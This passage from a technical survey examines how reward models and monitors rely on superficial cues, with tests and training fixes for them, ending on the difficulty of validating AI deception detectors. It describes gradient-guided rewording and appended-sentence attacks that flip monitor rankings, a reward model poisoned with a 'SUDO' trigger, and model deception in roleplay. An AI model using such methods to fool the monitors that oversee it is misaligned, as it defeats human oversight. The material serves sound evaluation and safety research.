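More recent work supports this. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data scored the same responses differently, with an average variance above 4, or a typical spread of about two points. The differences did not arise just because some models scored everything higher. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared ten leading open reward models and found that those built on Llama favoured language about agency, while those built on Gemma favoured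 language about communion.

Even with a fixed seed, retraining may produce a model that behaves differently. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning rather than reward models, and measured how often a model discloses its own failures. Retraining changed this rate but left accuracy the same. Changing only low-level details of the floating-point arithmetic, with the seed and data order fixed, could have the same effect.

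### When accuracy rises too fast

A shortcut can make the training curve rise unusually fast. In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models write their own preference pairs in two ways. In the first, they prompted the model to be a good assistant when writing the preferred response and a bad assistant when writing the rejected one. In the second, they shifted the model's activations slightly towards qualities such as honesty and helpfulness for one response, and away from them for the other.

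They then used each dataset for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs, with the policy itself serving as the reward model. A response scores higher the more its probability has grown relative to its probability under a frozen copy of the original policy. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher.

| Training data | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 300 | Step 600 |
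|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, opposing prompts | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2, steering | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3, opposing prompts | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3, steering | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Anyone choosing a dataset by these curves would have picked the opposing-prompt data. But on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, that data hardly changed the length-adjusted win rate, which went from 5.6% to 5.9% for Llama 3 and from 9.95% to 9.75% for Qwen2. The steered data raised it to 16.1% for Llama 3 and 17.2% for Qwen2.

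Chen and colleagues consider a rapid climb towards 100% a common sign that a model has found a superficial cue. For example, responses written under the "good" prompt might be full of phrases like "I'm happy to help!", while those written under the "bad" prompt might be curt. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the accuracy curves and win rates which cue the models used, or whether it was superficial.

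Answers from a deliberately bad assistant may be much worse. A model could reach 99% by recognising that difference without learning to choose between two decent answers, which would also explain the poor benchmark results. Chen and colleagues partly chose how easy the pairs were. With the strongest steering they tried, a separate reward model scored the intended response higher in 99.8% of pairs. They settled on weaker steering, which lowered that figure to 93.5%, because they worried that a wide gap would make the distinction trivial.

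*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) found that language models used as their own reward models in this way rely more on superficial token-level cues than reward models with a separate scoring layer do. A conventional reward model trained on the same pairs might therefore learn shortcuts more slowly.

A fast rise in accuracy is more suspicious when the labels come from people, because annotators contradict one another. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues got only about 70% of held-out human comparisons right. If a similar model suddenly reached 99%, the most likely explanation would be that something in the data reveals the label. A slow rise doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a subtle cue can take a long time to learn.

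One check that takes few resources is to train a second model on the same pairs with the essential information removed. If its accuracy rises as fast as the monitor's, a model can tell the pairs apart without that information.

### Judging pictures without seeing them

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to judge answers to questions about images, using a different dataset for each of three models. They then repeated the training and testing with the images removed. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset fell by an average of only 1.2 points. On one dataset, POVID, it fell from 100% to 99.5%, so a model trained and tested without images could nearly always pick the right description.

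The models that saw the images also relied on the text. When Li and colleagues hid the images only during testing, accuracy fell by just 2.8 points. The ordinary models averaged 91.4% on held-out data from their own dataset and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID scored as low as 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

Length explains part of this, as in the invented example. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs but in 67.8% of those in another dataset, RLHF-V. Ignoring ties, always choosing the shorter answer would be right about 68% of the time on POVID and 32% on RLHF-V. But the text-only models stayed highly accurate when the researchers balanced the lengths, so the models must also have used other cues. POVID's rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted, and Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned to treat descriptive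 details irrelevant to the question as a sign of a bad answer.

To measure the damage, they split each unfamiliar test set according to whether the text-only model got a pair right. On average, the ordinary model scored 39.5 points lower on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on the rest. Some of this gap may exist because those pairs are harder, but a model that relied mainly on the images should have shown a smaller one.

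### Who wrote the answer, and who judged it

Some cues come from the way researchers collected the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for them by training the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They compared the average probability that models trained with and without the pair gave to the correct preference. The difference shows how much the models had to memorise that pair.

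The responses in the PRISM dataset came from 21 language models. The reward models were not given these models' names, but the identity of the model that wrote each response predicted memorisation better than any of 11 other groups of features. The reward models had evidently learned to recognise each language model's style and to score responses from popular models higher. When a user preferred the response from a less popular model, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs in their training data and much worse on other pairs.

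This cue has some basis, since the reward models and the users favoured much the same language models, and better language models usually write better responses. But it is useless for a monitor that ranks several answers from a single policy, because the same model wrote them all. A reward model's accuracy on a test set of responses from several models may therefore overstate how well it will rank answers from one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also found a bias towards the styles of particular models in five high-quality reward models, along with biases related to length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the order of answers.

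The second dataset used responses from only one language model, which removes this cue. Here the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers therefore conclude that the reward models were memorising an artefact of recruitment. This is hard to establish because education and recruitment round almost coincide in this dataset, and the less educated users may have had different preferences.

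In both datasets, the reward models also did well on unseen pairs when the preferred response was longer or more complex, but had to memorise pairs where it was shorter or simpler. We would expect the 50 exceptions in the invented example to need memorising too. However, these findings are associations, and the estimates for single pairs are noisy because each pair was held out only five times.

Accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on the other dataset. After three epochs, it had fallen to 63% and 69%.

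### Reducing a shortcut's influence during training

One remedy is to give more weight to the pairs where the shortcut fails. Li and colleagues trained a text-only model alongside the main one and gave more weight to pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. The method depends on knowing where the shortcut lies, which here was in the text rather than the image.

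When the shortcut and the real evidence are in the same text, nobody can remove one by deleting part of the input. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit the text instead. Before training, they apply fixed rules to each preferred response that change its formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases but should leave the content alone. During training, their method compares the response's lead over the rejected one before and after each edit, and calculates

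sensitivity = average change in the lead + μ × share of edits that leave the preferred response behind

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity),

where the constant μ sets the size of the second term. If μ is 0.5 and a single edit cuts the lead from 2 points to 1.6, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair keeps 60% of its weight. If the edit turns the lead into a deficit, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

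The second term also counts a preferred response that already ranked below the other response before the edit. A model that relies on length gets the 50 exceptions in the invented example wrong, so any exception with a valid edit would get less weight, even though these are the pairs that could correct the model.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs good and bad answers written in various styles. In its Easy cases the style favours the better answer, in its Normal cases both answers have the same style, and in its Hard cases the style favours the worse answer.

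| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

Scores on Hard cases rise by 8.7 and 4.6 points, while scores on Easy ones barely change. But guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model has only improved from below chance to chance. Its three scores are now close to those of the invented model that gave length and reasoning equal weight.

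Liu and colleagues got better results the more often they updated the sensitivities. When they calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on Hard cases, which was worse than with standard training. They explain that an untrained reward model does not yet have the preferences that make a pair risky.

DynaCF can be used without knowing which way a cue biases the model or how strongly, but someone has to write rules that change only the cue. Pairs that the rules cannot edit keep their full weight, and the method doesn't examine cues in the rejected responses.

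Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, add penalties to the loss instead. Their method is also called PRISM but has nothing to do with the dataset. It needs a numerical measure of every cue it is to suppress. Ye and colleagues count characters for length and calculate the share of distinct words for lexical diversity, and they have GPT-4o rate qualities such as sycophancy. The loss for a pair is then

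−log sigmoid(lead − λ₁K) + λ₂R.

K is close to 1 when the two responses are similar on the measured cues and close to 0 when they are very different. The first term therefore requires a slightly larger lead when the cues do little to distinguish the responses. Since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, this strengthens the push from any pair by at most about 10%. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the model's scores and each cue across a batch of responses.

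On the benchmark RewardBench, the method scored 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model of the same size. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0%, slightly above the 70.1% of the best of the twelve other models compared. The scores it assigned had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while a standard model's scores correlated strongly with length.

Even so, it scored 90.6% on RM-Bench's Easy cases and 46.9% on the Hard ones, so style still strongly influenced its choices. One possible reason is that the cues it measured did not include formatting, which RM-Bench also varies.

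Training can also remove too much of the correlation with a cue. In the invented example, a perfect monitor's scores would correlate at 0.9 with length because correct answers there are usually longer, so the penalty would make that monitor less accurate. Ye and colleagues include helpfulness among the qualities that GPT-4o rates, though a good reward model's scores should correlate with helpfulness.

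Both methods work only on cues that someone has thought of. To deal with the authorship cue, DynaCF would need rules for rewriting a response in another model's style without changing its content, and PRISM would need a measure of how much a response resembles each model's writing. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out all the responses from particular language models, or all the judgments from particular groups of users, when evaluating a reward model. This still requires a record of which model wrote each response and which users judged it, but nobody has to describe the style that identifies the author.

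## Tests that separate tracking correctness from using a shortcut

A monitor that tracks correctness must pass two tests. In the sensitivity test, an engineer changes only whether an answer is correct, and the score must move in the right direction. In the invariance test, the engineer changes only irrelevant features, and the score must stay the same.

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 15 pencils and sells 20 pencils, and the question is how many are left. A correct solution reads "12 × 15 = 180. 180 − 20 = 160." Changing one digit, so that it ends in 150, makes it wrong but leaves its length, layout and vocabulary alone. A paraphrase changes all three but keeps it right: "Twelve boxes of fifteen pencils make 180 pencils, and selling 20 of them leaves 160." Three invented reward models might score the versions like this:

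| Version | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (right) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One digit altered (wrong) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Paraphrase (right) | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

A reward model's scores have no fixed scale, so a change in score means little unless it is compared with another change. Model A lowers its score by 3 points for the error and 0.2 for the rewording, which is close to ideal. Model B passes the invariance test because it gives everything the same score. Model C lowers its score for the error but lowers it more when the equations are removed, so it would rank a wrong solution written in equations above a correct one written in words.

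The test could also change the digit in the question. If each box now holds 16 pencils, the unchanged solution is wrong. A monitor that only checks the arithmetic inside a solution would catch the first error but miss this one.

### Taking the question away

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much reward models for maths depend on the question. They generated several solutions to each problem and had a reward model pick one. They then repeated the selection with the question deleted, and again with the question replaced by one from a different problem. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged across four sets of maths problems.

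| Generator and reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 1.5B (best of 16) | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 7B (best of 16) | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B scoring outcomes (best of 8) | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B scoring steps (best of 8) | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

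Deleting the question changes reward models' scores very little. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly assess whether a solution is internally consistent, rather than whether it follows from the problem.

The Qwen results are weak evidence for this because selection helped so little. With the smaller Skywork model, it added only 2.1 points, so there was little benefit to lose. On MATH500, one of the four sets, deleting the question raised the result from 85.4% to 86.0%, a difference of three problems out of 500. The Llama results are more informative. Selection by the outcome model added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so about 70% of the benefit remained.

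That still doesn't make the model's method a shortcut. A solution usually repeats the numbers it needs, and anyone can spot the error in "180 − 20 = 150" without seeing the question. The question is necessary only for catching solutions based on a misreading of it, which may be a minority of the wrong ones.

The results with the wrong question show that both Llama models evidently use the question when they have one, though they can manage fairly well without one. When the question belongs to another problem, every candidate is a wrong answer to it, so a good verifier has no reason to prefer one over another. Its selections should do no better than a single random answer, and neither Llama model's did. A model that ignored the question would have kept its full advantage over random selection.

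Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions with random values, which is close to putting 16 pencils in each box. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, this changed the smaller Skywork model's scores more than deleting or swapping the question did. This looks like the right kind of sensitivity. But they measured only the size of the change, so we can't tell whether the scores fell, as they should have.

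Deleting the question would reveal that a monitor relies on the length of the solution, because its scores would not change. But a monitor that counts how many of the question's numbers reappear in the solution would pass this test. Its scores would change sharply if the question were missing or mismatched, even though it never checks the mathematics.

### Rewording an answer

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a much harsher version of the paraphrase test. The test starts with a pair of responses that the reward model ranks correctly. A program uses the model's gradients to find the five tokens in each response that most affect the gap between the two scores. GPT-4o then rewords those places, with instructions to preserve the meaning. The program repeats this up to 15 times and stops as soon as the ranking flips.

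A separate attack leaves the responses alone and appends a sentence to each. The better one gets a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and the worse one gets an assurance that it is helpful and safe. The program tries five such pairs of sentences. On 2,312 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the results were as follows:

| Reward model | Ranked correctly at first | Of these, flipped by rewording | Of these, flipped by added sentences |
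|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

These figures measure how often a search could find a rewording that flips the ranking, which is different from how often an ordinary rewording flips it. The first rate matters when someone is trying to evade an alarm, because they can search for the worst case, and a policy in training can in effect do the same. If a monitor ranks answers nobody has tampered with, the rate for ordinary rewordings applies.

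Some of the flips may also be legitimate. In one example, a user says that drinking makes them feel better, and the better response gently suggests other ways to handle stress. The reworded version opens with "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". The advice is the same, but the breezy tone arguably makes it a worse reply to someone who may have a drinking problem.

The same three models had reversal rates of 60% to 64% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. However, they had initially ranked only 14% to 28% of the pairs correctly, far below chance, so the test covered an unusual minority of cases.

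Ordinary rewording appears to have a much smaller effect. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite every response in their benchmark once, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the content. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

This is reassuring but incomplete, because accuracy can barely move while many verdicts change. Suppose a model ranks 66 of 100 pairs correctly, and rewording flips 10 of those to wrong and 9 of the others to right. Accuracy drops by one point, but 19 verdicts have changed. An engineer should therefore count changed verdicts and compare how far the rewording moves each lead with how far a real error moves it.

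A rewording test can only expose a monitor's reliance on cues that the rewording changes. Swapping a few words for synonyms barely changes length or layout, so a monitor that scores longer answers higher would still pass.

### Giving a much weaker model the same task

Li and colleagues exposed shortcuts in their picture datasets with a model that saw only the text. A weak baseline like this can be far simpler than theirs.

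Personalized RewardBench contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each pair comes with a list of points that one user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers, one to cover those points and the other to avoid them. Instructions like these can easily make the two answers differ in style, so Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. One used only the relative frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used the number of tokens, the number of sentences, the average sentence length, the variety of the vocabulary and the density of punctuation.

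The classifiers averaged about 64% accuracy, ranging from 61% to 65% across the three subject areas. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style does not reliably reveal the answer. But 64% is well above chance, and the six conventional reward models they tested averaged only 54% to 71% on the same benchmark.

The comparison may be even less favourable. The classifiers seem to have labelled answers one at a time, while a reward model only has to say which of two is better, and that is easier. Assume that the classifiers' scores for preferred and rejected answers follow normal distributions a distance d apart, as in the earlier example of harmful requests. Then

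accuracy on single answers = Φ(d / 2)

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d / √2).

An accuracy of 64% on single answers gives d = 0.72, which corresponds to 69% on pairs. Only one of the six reward models did better than that.

None of this shows that the reward models used style. The classifiers had trained on pairs from this benchmark, so they had learned which way its stylistic cues point. A reward model trained elsewhere might favor the opposite. To check, an engineer could split the pairs by whether the style classifier gets them right, as Li and colleagues did with their text-only model. If a reward model with 67% accuracy overall scores about 67% on both groups, it isn't relying on those cues. If it scores 80% where the classifier is right and 44% where the classifier is wrong, style explains most of its success.

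When a baseline classifier scores at chance, that rules out only the cues the classifier can use. Neither classifier could have detected a telltale phrase such as "as you requested", because the function-word classifier ignores word order and the other doesn't use words at all.

### Holding out more than random rows

Randomly held-out cases contain the same shortcuts as the training data, but holding out a whole source, generator or level of difficulty can break the link between a shortcut and correctness.

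*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) applies such a test to verifiers that judge computer programs without running them. The verifier sees two to five programs written for the same competition problem and has to pick the only one that passes every test. All the programs in a list come from the same language model, so recognising an author's style does not help. Picking at random would succeed 32.1% of the time, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

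The training lists contained programs by small language models, and their wrong programs passed at most half of the tests. The verifiers then faced four test sets, none of which shared a problem with the training data:

- similar lists
- lists written by larger language models
- near-misses, where the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests
- similar lists with misleading edits, which made wrong programs look better and the right one look worse

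| Verifier | Similar | Larger generators | Near-misses | Misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, long reasoning | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7B, brief explanations | 57.7% | 51.8% | 38.6% | 52.2% |
| 7B, reasoning up to 4,096 tokens | 59.5% | 55.0% | 46.7% | 44.0% |
| 14B, long reasoning | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |

The two 7-billion-parameter verifiers show why one held-out score is not enough. Their scores are less than two points apart on similar lists, but the reasoning verifier scores eight points higher on near-misses and eight points lower on misleading edits. Which one to deploy depends on whether subtle bugs or deceptive code are the greater danger.

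The best verifier loses 21 points on near-misses. It could be using a shortcut, since a verifier trained on badly broken programs may have learned to look for signs of obvious failure. But near-misses are also harder to judge, even for a verifier that tracks correctness. Training a second verifier on near-misses and testing both on the same new lists would help separate these explanations. If the second did much better, the first verifier's easy training examples would explain the drop.

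The best verifier loses only 4 points on larger generators, but each of these belongs to the same family as one of the smaller generators. For example, Llama 3.1 70B replaces Llama 3.1 8B. A cue shared by a whole family would survive this change, so the result is weaker evidence about programs from an unfamiliar developer's models. Testing on a held-out source reveals reliance on a cue only if the source lacks that cue.

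### Pairs built to mislead

In RM-Bench's Hard cases, style favours the worse answer. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the benchmark has 1,327 prompts, each with three preferred and three rejected responses that vary in length and formatting. Pairing each preferred response with each rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt, three each at the Easy, Normal and Hard levels. The rejected responses can be hard to spot from content alone. *FastGuide* (2026) describes them as containing "a small but decisive error", unsafe guidance or a needless refusal.

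The three levels make it possible to estimate sensitivity and invariance separately. Suppose that when the styles match, the better response's lead follows a normal distribution with mean c and standard deviation 1, and that a difference in style adds or subtracts s. Then

Easy = Φ(c + s), Normal = Φ(c), Hard = Φ(c − s).

A high c means the model responds strongly to content, and an s of zero means style has no effect. The scores below come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), and the last two columns are calculated from the Easy and Hard scores.

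| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content, c | Style, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| InternLM2 20B | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The formula is crude, but it predicts the Normal scores to within 3 points. It also shows that the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model beats InternLM2 by almost 10 points on Easy pairs because it responds nearly three times as much to style, even though it responds slightly less to content. Style affects the Skywork model more than content does, so it scores below 50% on Hard pairs.

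The training data seem to matter more than model size here. *Patterning in Practice* also describes a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on Skywork's preference data. It scored 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%, almost the same as the model three times as large.

Scores have since risen a good deal. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 at 92.8% on RM-Bench, averaged over the Easy, Normal and Hard levels. That average requires at least 78.4% on Hard pairs, even with perfect scores on the other two levels.

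The rewording attack flipped 41% of this same model's correct rankings. The two results are compatible, since RM-Bench varies a few broad features of style, while the attack searches for individual words that change the ranking. A high score on RM-Bench is therefore evidence specifically of resistance to length and formatting. The benchmark is also public, so developers can train on similar variations, and a model may learn to discount only those.

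RewardBench 2 makes the choice harder because in most of its 1,865 cases the monitor must pick the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25% instead of 50%. Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. They collected new human prompts for it, while they point out that most other benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers later use to judge the finished policy. The best two systems in the June comparison scored 84.1% and 85.0%.

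A small part of RewardBench 2, the 102 "Ties" cases, tests invariance and sensitivity together. Each case has several equally correct answers. If the request is to name a prime number below ten, for example, then 2, 3, 5 and 7 are all right and 9 is wrong. According to a tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean, every correct answer should score above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones. A model that gives the answer 7 a score of 5, the answer 2 a score of 1 and the answer 9 a score of 0 meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the arbitrary four-point gap between 7 and 2 is larger than the one-point gap between 2 and 9.

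### Looking inside the monitor

The tests so far use only the monitor's inputs and outputs. Its internal computations might show directly whether it relies on length or logic, if we can interpret them correctly.

A conventional reward model is easy to analyze because its last step is a weighted sum, score = w·h + b, where h is the model's internal state at the final token. That state is the sum of what each part of the network added to it, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per part. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, used this to examine two open reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, making 64 parts per model. In the Skywork model, the last layer's feed-forward part was among the ten largest contributors in at least 198 of every 200 response pairs, whether they tested helpfulness, safety or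 correctness.

A part's large contribution to the score suggests that it is important, but testing whether it has a causal effect requires changing its activations. Nadaf ran the model on the better response, replaced one part's activations with those from the worse response, and measured how much the score changed. On one helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward part contributed 5.6 points, more than any other part, but replacing its activations had almost no effect. Replacing the first feed-forward part's activations changed the score by 30 points.

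Across the 64 parts, the rank correlation between contribution and causal effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. It would be close to 1 if contribution predicted causal effect well. The exact figures mean little, because they come from only one pair of responses for each of three qualities. Disturbing the first layer would also disrupt almost any computation, since everything later depends on it, so a big effect there doesn't mean that the model judges answers in that layer.

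In another experiment, internal and causal evidence seemed to agree. Nadaf found directions in the Skywork model's activations for concepts such as agreement, verbosity and hedging, and measured how closely each aligned with w. Adding a concept's direction to the activations then raised the score in proportion to that alignment:

| Concept | Alignment with w | Rise in score per unit added | Ratio |
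|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.9 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.8 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.9 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.9 |

The nearly constant ratio calls for caution because the second measurement may mostly repeat the first. If the direction reaches the final weighted sum more or less unchanged, the score must rise by the alignment times a constant. Confidence and hedging are also near opposites, yet both raise the score, so the directions may share some more general quality of the preferred examples used to find them. When Nadaf compared actual responses, the Skywork model gave longer ones lower scores, although the verbosity direction raises its score. That comparison used only three pairs, so the conflict is unresolved.

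A sparse autoencoder is a second network that gives a finer view of a model's activations by re-expressing them as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that, for the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a small classifier using these features was 94.6% accurate at distinguishing the original pairs from reworded pairs that had flipped the ranking. The same classifier was 50.9% accurate on the raw activations, which is about chance.

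Part of that success came from the detector recognising GPT-4o, which had done all the rewording. When Claude did the rewording instead, accuracy fell to 72.5%. Testing with a held-out generator thus showed that the detector, which was built to find a reward model's shortcuts, had learned a shortcut itself.

The causal test was even less successful. The 200 features that rewording had raised the most were good signs of an attack, but suppressing them restored the correct ranking in only 29.5% of the flipped pairs. Suppressing them also spoiled 14.2% of the rankings that had been correct before any rewording, and lowered the model's score on RewardBench 2 from 87.0% to 81.4%.

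The method worked far better on a model with a planted flaw. This reward model had been trained on poisoned data so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences, and the word flipped 92.5% of its correct rankings on the harmlessness data. Suppressing features restored 95.1% of the flipped rankings while spoiling only 4.4% of the ordinary ones. A trigger word probably acts through a few features, while rewording acts through many. Most natural shortcuts are likely to be more like rewording, so an internal finding about them is best treated as a suggestion of which property of real inputs to vary in the next test.

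### When the cue really is evidence of quality

All of these tests assume that someone can say which features are irrelevant. It is hard to say whether a clear layout is irrelevant, because careful people tend both to lay out their work well and to get it right, and readers may want a clear layout for its own sake.

Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and 80% of the correct ones but 50% of the incorrect ones are clearly laid out. A clearly laid out solution then has a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62% chance of being correct, and any other solution has a 29% chance. A monitor that cannot follow the mathematics makes fewer mistakes if it uses the layout, which is reasonable if the only aim is to predict which solutions are correct.

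Relying on the layout becomes a fault when the monitor has better evidence. If the second line contains 180 − 20 = 150, the solution is wrong however neat it is. The layout should matter less as the direct evidence gets stronger, which RM-Bench's Hard pairs test. Relying on layout is also a fault if whoever writes the solutions can improve it without improving the mathematics. Once every solution is clearly laid out, a clear layout leaves the chance of correctness at 50%, and a monitor that still trusts it will be overconfident.

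Ignoring layout would be a mistake when it is part of what people want. Ma and colleagues suggest that reward models beat chance on their benchmark, without being told anything about the user, because many users want what most readers want, such as a clear structure and advice they can act on. Human raters also found the preferred answers somewhat more helpful in general, at about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. Using these general qualities is reasonable, but it will fail for a user with unusual wishes. When Gemini 3 Flash received the list of what each user wanted, its accuracy rose from 72–76% to about 98%.

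Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test this directly by making style what the user asks for. Each of their 1,097 cases has four acceptable responses in different styles and four prompts, each written so that a different response fits best. In one case, a prompt asking for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal response, while a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a chatty, detailed one. Because the responses stay the same across the four prompts, a monitor that always prefers the same style is right exactly a quarter of the time, and one that ignores style is right a quarter of the time on average.

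The reward models adjust to the request, but not reliably. The best model chose correctly in 49.3% of cases. On pairs, the most accurate model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked 70.0% correctly, while a fixed preference that ignored the request would score 50%.

Zhou and Li also worded each prompt in three ways to test whether a model would rank the four responses in the same order every time. The Skywork model did so for 58% of prompts. Two models trained by direct preference optimisation were about equally consistent, at 56% and 59%, but they ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly. A monitor that always applied the same preference, whether or not it tracked correctness, would be 100% consistent. Consistency therefore has to be judged together with accuracy, as in the pencil example, where Model B was perfectly stable but failed to detect the error.

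Before testing for shortcuts, then, an engineer has to write down what the monitor is supposed to judge. For a verifier of maths solutions, layout belongs on the list of features that must not matter. For a chat assistant's reward model it may belong on the other list, at least for some prompts. With that settled, each test can expose a different kind of shortcut:

| Test | Shortcut it can expose |
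|---|---|
| Change one detail so that a right answer becomes wrong | Judging by length, layout or fluency, which the change leaves alone |
| Delete the question, or swap in another | Judging the answer without regard to what was asked |
| Reword the answer | Reliance on particular words, stock phrases or tone |
| Give the task to a model that sees only style | Stylistic cues in the test data, which the monitor may also be using |
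| Hold out a source, generator or level of difficulty | Cues found only in the training sources, such as an author's style or signs of obvious failure |
| Pair good style with wrong content | Giving length or formatting more weight than content |
| Keep the answers and change the request | A fixed taste in style |
| Find internal features and suppress them | A cue that acts through a few features, such as a planted trigger word |

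## Monitors whose test labels are themselves in doubt

All of these tests require knowing which answers are right. That is easy when an altered digit makes a sum wrong, but much harder for a deception detector, a monitor meant to flag outputs in which a model is trying to mislead someone. A false statement may be an honest mistake, so the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which nobody can look up.

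Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack the examples they need to validate a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. To measure a detector's error rates, researchers need cases they can confidently label deceptive or honest, and those labels require claims about the model's beliefs and goals.

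We make such claims about animals fairly easily. An animal usually wants food, safety or a mate, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model we are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and in a plain conversation its only actions are the statements we are trying to judge. Several combinations of belief and goal can therefore fit the same transcript.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

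Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may have learned only a response to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who has obviously stopped believing it, that suggests habit more than an intent to deceive.

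Roleplay causes a different problem. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were and described its own ramrod posture and unwavering expression in the style of a novel. MASK would label this response dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, just as an actor isn't. When they asked Gemini who would write such a prompt, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

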